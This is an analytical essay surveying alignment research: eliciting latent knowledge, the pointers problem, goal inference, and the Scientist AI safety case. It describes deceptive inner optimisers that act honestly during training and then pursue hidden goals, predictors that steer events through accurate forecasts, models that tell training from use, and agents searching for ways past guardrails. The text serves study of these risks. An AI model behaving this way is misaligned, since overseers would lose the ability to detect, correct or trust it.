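The report treats research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it would fail. The builder first suggests asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but might not expose one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of.

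AI assistants could teach people about more tricks. But explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it did. People could instead try to adopt the best predictive model as their own, but it might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

The builder then tries to make the human simulator harder to learn. Penalizing complexity might work, because a human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, but a larger predictor can make translation more complicated while that model stays the same size. Penalizing slow answers is more promising, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. The training questions would have to be difficult enough to make simulating a person slow, and the report leaves open whether anyone can design such questions.

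Another penalty targets reporters that need the finished video before they can answer. The rationale is that the predictor must compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera shows. The penalty can fail if a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, because the reporter can then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether that is true.

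A single conceivable failure is enough for the breaker to win, so these cases don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought the simplest method could plausibly produce a translator, and saw no sign that the problem was insurmountable. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published soon afterwards, still described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. A later approach, in the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to.

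### What people's values refer to

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), published a year before the vault report, described a similar difficulty in learning what people want. In its example, an AI system shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a country that gets little attention. People rank such a world lower only if they notice the evidence, which is most likely to appear in pictures of news broadcasts. The system may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

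Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, which are things they infer rather than sense directly. People care about trees, cars and each other, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how those things really are. For example, someone can want a person who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether that is true.

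Some things people care about may not exist. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do. If the system used the person's model of the world, the goal would stay well defined, but the system would make worse predictions. A more accurate model might contain nothing that corresponds to the goal. Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because they often can't predict what a complicated action will do.

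The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a person's concepts. Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. It also affects hand-written goals, because an engineer who writes "diamond" in a formula is using a concept from their own model of the world.

### Might learned models share human concepts?

Wentworth is more optimistic about the concept of a tree than about the concept of a ghost. Trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and studying one tree teaches you something about others. An alien or a machine with a very different model of the world could therefore find the concept useful too. If this holds for most of what people care about, accurate models will tend to contain human concepts, and engineers will only have to find them.

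Richens and Everitt's theorem partly supports this reply by showing that a reliably capable agent must have learned a causal model of whatever matters to its goal. But the theorem doesn't specify where a neural network stores that model or in what form. For example, LeWorldModel's training would score a rotated set of latent states just as highly.

In experiments, learned concepts have only sometimes matched people's. OK-Robot usually found the object a user named, which suggests that its networks and its users categorized household objects in similar ways. But neurosymbolic networks could add handwritten digits almost perfectly while misreading nearly every digit. OK-Robot's networks had learned from pictures paired with text, while the digit networks had learned only from sums, so whether a network's concepts match people's seems to depend as much on its training data as on the accuracy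 of its predictions.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that don't represent the world in concepts people would recognise. They point out that researchers could identify some of the calculations inside large language models but could not identify many others. These models may use human concepts throughout, or they may do part of their work in a form that has no short explanation.

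An advanced AI system may well understand English, but telling it to protect the diamond isn't enough, because its actions depend on what the search maximises. If the search scores only the video, a system that understands exactly what people mean by "diamond" will still put a picture in front of the camera. Asking the system questions in English doesn't solve the problem either, because a human simulator also gives fluent answers.

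### Locating a person's goals by calculation

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a way to avoid translating concepts one at a time. Under the proposal, engineers train a world model only to predict observations and write the search over actions by hand. One program then looks for the human operator inside the model and estimates how that person would act in many situations. Another works out which goal best explains those actions. The search uses that goal, which is already a function of the model's latent states.

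The calculation favours goals that are simple and that the operator pursues well. Let K(u) be the length in bits of the shortest program for goal u, and q(u) the probability that a randomly chosen way of acting would achieve u at least as well as the operator does. The weight of u is then proportional to

2^(−K(u)) / q(u).

A goal that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. It can make up the difference if random behaviour is about a thousand times less likely to match the operator's success at it than at the simpler goal.

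This proposal adds the assumptions that people have fairly simple goals and are fairly good at achieving them, which are the kind of normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann called for. If people are worse at achieving their goals than the proposal assumes, the calculation may return a simple goal that the operator would reject.

The researchers tested the calculation only on a very small example, with a few possible goals and ways of acting. They did not know how to identify a person, or any other computation, inside a neural network. The program might also select a chess computer or a thermostat instead of a person, because either can look like a more capable agent with a simpler goal. They mention infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that solves the identification problem in principle, but not for a trained network.

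Their design also relies on learning in places where it could produce new goals. The hand-written search would need trained shortcuts to run fast enough, and these shortcuts could misgeneralise. By the end of the project, one of the researchers considered unintended goals in the learned parts the main problem with the approach. Another had come to expect that the most capable systems would also learn their search procedure, which would leave engineers no hand-written search to connect the goal to.

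## AI that only predicts: whether learning can stay out of the goals

Engineers who can't connect a goal to a learned world model could instead build a system that has no goal and only answers questions, leaving the decisions to people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to AI agents. The design uses learning for much more than perception, but it tries to keep learning out of the goals by training the system only to predict.

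Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. That July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case, which sets out mathematical arguments and design requirements but doesn't report results from a trained Scientist AI.

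### How Scientist AI would learn

The 2025 proposal has two learned parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine estimates the probability that an answer is true. Each theory's weight is proportional to

2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory),

so short theories that fit the data count most. The inference machine averages over the theories. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives a new drug an 80% chance of causing harm while the other gives it 2%. The right answer is 41%. A network trained in the usual way might settle on the second theory and answer 2%. Nobody can calculate the average over all theories exactly, so a neural network would approximate it.

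Much of what people write is false, so *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. If a flat-earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data would record only that the website stated this. The system would treat the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why somebody wrote it, and would probably give that explanation almost no weight. Users could then ask the system whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it.

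This addresses the problem of the guarded vault, where a network might report what people would believe about the diamond instead of where it is. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. That depends on whether the network learns the intended meaning of "is true". Outside mathematics and science, the data would contain few directly verified facts, so the network could learn "informed people believe it" instead. The safety case assumes that the network generalises correctly here and leaves experiments to check this. It also acknowledges that the network may have knowledge it can't express in sentences.

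LawZero has specified what the rewriting must achieve, but not an algorithm for doing it. It also plans to train the full system from scratch, because an existing language model may have learned human drives along with human language.

### Why its designers expect no hidden aims

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and limit the affordances to giving probabilities. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only for accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one trained to give a certain class double weight does.

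To support this aim, the system would keep no memory between questions, so it could not follow a plan from one answer to the next. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that the answer could not affect the outcome being predicted.

The main safeguard is called consequence-invariant training in the safety case. Engineers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward or select a version for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of an action, including publishing a forecast, but training doesn't favour a version because its forecasts lead to a particular future.

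Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with a safety check, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

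The proof is short, and the difficult part is showing that R and C are small. The safety case gives the example of a predictor that checks a chatbot's replies for harm to users' mental health. To seriously harm 100 users, the chatbot might need the predictor to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 would be only 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

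Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 had learned that flattery is always harmless, and the chatbot did its damage through flattery, the chance of a predictor making all 10,000 mistakes could be about one in 1,000. Mobileye's redundant sensors have the same problem, since a small correlation cancels most of the benefit. According to the safety case, a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but is likely to be rare and to conflict with the consistency that training rewards.

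C is just as uncertain. Training is meant to find networks that would almost never arise at random, and nobody knows whether the methods that find accurate predictors also tend to find dangerous ones. One test proposed in the safety case is to train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar training error. The search could refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

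With unlimited computing power, the predictor would approach the ideal probabilities for its data, so the argument would no longer need C or R. Engineers would still have to show that those probabilities were good enough to keep the system safe. Even the bound measures danger by the ideal probabilities rather than by what really happens, so it doesn't cover a hazard that doesn't show up in the data.

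### Forecasts that change what they predict

A predictor can influence the world even if it only publishes honest probabilities. In an example from the safety case, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. People act on the published forecast, so any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability of a step to the right.

A predictor could use this to move the number to 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the number was below 10, and a 25% chance whenever it was above. The number would drift right by half a step per turn on average, reach 10 after about 20 turns, and stay nearby. Every forecast would be correct, so a test of accuracy could not detect the steering.

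Ordinary engineering could produce such a predictor by accident. A version that always forecasts 50% makes the best guess of the number right half the time, while one that forecasts either 25% or 75% makes it right three-quarters of the time. If engineers measure accuracy after deployment and keep the more accurate one, they select a predictor that makes the world easier to predict.

Consequence-invariant training rules this out by using only data recorded before the forecasts. In its formal version, training must also treat mirror-image futures alike. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to 10, because it would have to treat 10 and −10 the same way. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, and the safety case notes this limitation.

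The rule could be hard to keep over several generations of a product. The safety case allows later observations to enter a larger dataset for the next training run. That run doesn't reward the predictor for influencing people, but a company may keep the designs that customers liked or that seemed most accurate in use. The company would then be selecting for consequences, even if every training run followed the rule.

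Some questions also have more than one correct answer. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a forecaster announces 5%, but a 90% chance if the forecaster announces 90%, because customers would then withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate if announced. In LawZero's design, hand-written code outside the predictor chooses between them using a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less risk of harm. Making that choice requires a goal, which people specify by hand.

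### Could an optimiser develop inside the predictor?

Training rewards a network for accurate outputs without specifying how it should calculate them. Some researchers worry that the network could learn to run its own search, with a goal nobody chose. The best-known version of this argument comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter adapt it to networks that learn to predict what people would do.

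In their version, a goal-seeking part develops inside the network and controls its output. This part represents that wrong predictions during training would change the network, including the part itself. It therefore predicts accurately throughout training, which would make the network look exactly like an honest predictor. After training ends, it uses the network's outputs to pursue its own goal.

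Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that there is no reason for the goal-seeking part to represent a future beyond the current calculation. That part developed because it helped with a prediction, and nothing that happens after the prediction affects how useful the part was.

Cohen and Hutter also reply that training should replace the goal-seeking part or put it to better use. During training, another part of the network must work out what a person would do, and the goal-seeking part only approves the result, which a component with a constant output could do just as well. Training continues to adjust the network even when its predictions are accurate, so accuracy doesn't protect the goal-seeking part. They don't consider this argument conclusive. It is clearest when the two parts are separate. If the same machinery both plans for its own goal and predicts how people plan, removing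 it could make the predictions worse.

Cohen also co-wrote both Scientist AI papers, which also argue that secret planning would use computing power the network needs for prediction, so it should increase the network's prediction error. This is reasonable while computing power is scarce, but a goal that the network rarely acts on might need very little of it.

LawZero's *Research* describes a recent experiment that bears on whether a network could tell training from use. The researchers tested language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, either blanking out some of a model's internal activity or adding random noise to it while the model read a particular sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often perfectly, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers blank out activity during training and sometimes add noise when a model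 is in use, so a model that can distinguish the two could tell whether it is being trained or used.

This weakens the first reply a little, because information about training may be available inside a network. But answering multiple-choice questions about the disturbances doesn't show that the models would use the information for a goal of their own. The safety case also cites growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in current AI systems. Developers usually train those systems further with rewards, so the evidence doesn't settle the question for pure predictors.

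### Does good prediction need goal-directed attention?

According to Cohen and Hutter, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that very good prediction requires decisions about what to think about next. Those decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control, so the part of the system that makes these decisions might try to gain control over people.

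Cohen and Hutter accept that a predictor may contain such a part, but doubt that the part would represent its choices as affecting the outside world. It could use a simple model in which its choices affect only the current calculation, or a more complicated one in which they also affect a computer on Earth and everything around it. Both models fit its past experience equally well, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before the prediction was finished. It should therefore favor the simpler model.

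The argument holds even if the predictor knows a great deal about the Earth. It needs that knowledge to predict people, but it doesn't need a theory of how unusual calculations might affect the hardware. Accuracy on the current question is also a short-term goal, and seizing control of the world would be a slow way to achieve it.

The reply is less convincing for a predictor that can use tools. If it can search the web or run code while working on an answer, its choices have visible effects outside the calculation, and the simple model no longer explains its experience. LawZero's design already includes a learned component, the Explainer, that proposes statements to consider before the system answers. The safety case allows tools if they improve the current prediction and don't train the predictor to steer events. It requires any learned part that selects tools to aim only at better predictions,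 but that is still a goal, and the part can use the tools to pursue it. The safety case leaves the design of such systems to future work.

### Hostile hypotheses

Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility in 2016, which Cohen and Hutter restate. A powerful predictor must consider many explanations of its data. In some of them, intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data, perhaps to influence whoever is using the predictor. These beings reproduce the real data for a long time, then insert a few well-timed falsehoods. If the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, it will repeat the falsehoods.

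More data won't rule out the hypothesis as long as its predictions are correct, so its weight depends on how simple it is. Christiano's argument works only if the hypothesis is about as simple as the ordinary explanation. A theory that derives the data directly from physical laws has to specify both the laws and where in the universe the data come from. A theory about beings who pursue their interests might have a short description from which much of the rest follows.

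Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings don't make the explanation shorter. To reproduce the data, the beings would have to pick our world and the right place in it, which takes as much information as specifying both in the ordinary explanation. Suppose the beings choose from a list of important worlds they could influence. A theory that our world comes from such a list, without the beings, is simpler and has made the same predictions so far. If describing the beings takes 20 extra bits, the hostile theory gets about a millionth of the simpler theory's weight.

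Christiano considered it possible, but not likely, that his argument was correct for real systems. Nobody can write down these theories and compare their lengths, and a trained network doesn't examine every possible theory. Cohen and Hutter's reply seems stronger, because the beings do appear to be an unnecessary addition.

LawZero's safety case adds that a hostile explanation would show up when people asked the system to explain its data, and would raise the system's estimates of harm. That would help if the explanation predicted that the beings would do damage. But in Christiano's scenario, the falsehoods could include reassuring answers about harm. If such an explanation dominated the ideal probabilities, the safety bound would not detect the problem, because it measures danger by those same probabilities.

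### A predictor as a check on other AI

A system that only predicts can still help control one that acts. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If a safety rule is ambiguous, the guardrail can block an action that violates any of several reasonable interpretations. In the short term, developers could adapt existing language models for this job.

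The safety case applies a similar check to the predictor's own answers. Let H be the harm to avoid. Hand-written code withholds an answer if

logit P(H | answer released) − logit P(H | answer withheld) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. With α = 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

Small risks can accumulate. A thousand answers that each add 0.01 would all pass the check, but if their effects added up, the total of 10 would turn a risk of one in a million into about 2%. The safety case also requires engineers to check or limit the total risk.

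An agent that searches for ways past the guardrail is harder to stop, because it can find the guardrail's errors just as a planner can find errors in its world model. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks and to spend extra time on suspicious cases. They acknowledge that the guardrail still may not guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

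The guardrail again combines a hand-specified goal with a learned description of the world. People write H in ordinary language and choose α, while the trained predictor determines what H covers in practice. According to the safety case, a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation might by itself solve the alignment problem, but H need not be perfect, because it serves only as a safety limit and the predictor has no drive to exploit gaps in H. An agent behind the guardrail might have such a drive.

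People could also turn the predictor into an agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a network may predict which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails. A simple program could query the predictor for what a capable agent would do next, carry out that action, and include the result in the next query. Scientist AI's designers regard this as misuse, and their proof doesn't cover it.

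### Learned perception with classical planning

In February 2026, Byrnes, who had criticised LeCun's fixed cost function, discussed another way to keep learning out of the goals. Responding to his post arguing that AI trained by reinforcement learning would become ruthless, a reader had proposed combining human-like learned perception, older hand-written planning methods and the language skills of an LLM. Developers could even train the whole system by reinforcement learning, then discard the part that chooses actions and keep the world model. They would still have to make the world model's representations understandable, but the reader expected that to be easier than giving an agent the right goals.

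Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to read such a world model. He imagined one with 10 million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections between them. A plan would be a list of perhaps a few thousand concept numbers, and an engineer would have to work out from it whether the plan would kill anyone. People use and revise their knowledge several times a second. If a machine made five changes a second, an inspector who spent one minute on each would need 300 hours to check one hour of changes, and a competitor who skipped the inspection would be far ahead.

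Byrnes also argued that useful autonomy needs reinforcement learning. A mathematician who tries a proof strategy and fails is less likely to try it on the next similar problem. He regards this as reinforcement learning and thinks people depend on it whenever they work out something new. A machine without it could not start a company or do original research on its own, and somebody will want to build a machine that can.

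The reader didn't deny that people learn this way, but thought their ability to find useful abstractions in what they perceive is what sets them apart from current AI. Part of the disagreement was about terminology. The reader counted temporal-difference learning, which updates estimates of future reward from experience, as a classical method, while Byrnes counted it as reinforcement learning. If a planner uses temporal-difference learning, training still shapes which actions the planner prefers, so the proposal doesn't confine learning to perception. The reader also wanted the planner to use intuitions about which options are interesting, and people would have to write those intuitions by hand or train them.

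The reader's most practical suggestion was to test plans inside the world model. Engineers could simulate what a policy would do, look for deaths or strange side effects, set traps that tempt it to misbehave, and discard any policy that looked suspicious. These tests could find dangers that nobody would notice by reading the policy's code. Byrnes asked how anyone would recognise 200 million deaths in a list of unlabelled concepts. The reader thought researchers could learn to interpret a compact, human-like model, and that this would be easier than copying the brain's learning methods. But the reader didn't explain how to check an automated interpreter. Errors in the model would also carry over to the tests, which is a serious weakness if the planner has already searched for plans that exploit those errors.

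Scientist AI would avoid some of this difficulty by expressing its hypotheses as sentences and changing its knowledge only between training runs. It would also learn more slowly than the machine Byrnes had in mind, and some of its knowledge might never appear in those sentences.

Byrnes's objections are strongest for machines that learn and act alone for months. The reader's example was a driving model that reliably predicts traffic for 30 seconds, which would be valuable even if it couldn't run a company or do science. Byrnes thought this missed the larger danger, though he didn't argue that it would fail. He was asking how to make very capable autonomous machines safe, which he said nobody knows how to do. The reader suggested that countries agree to build only human-level machines, not superintelligent ones. Byrnes answered that a human-level machine could be copied a million times and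 run faster than a person, so the agreement would have to cover it too.
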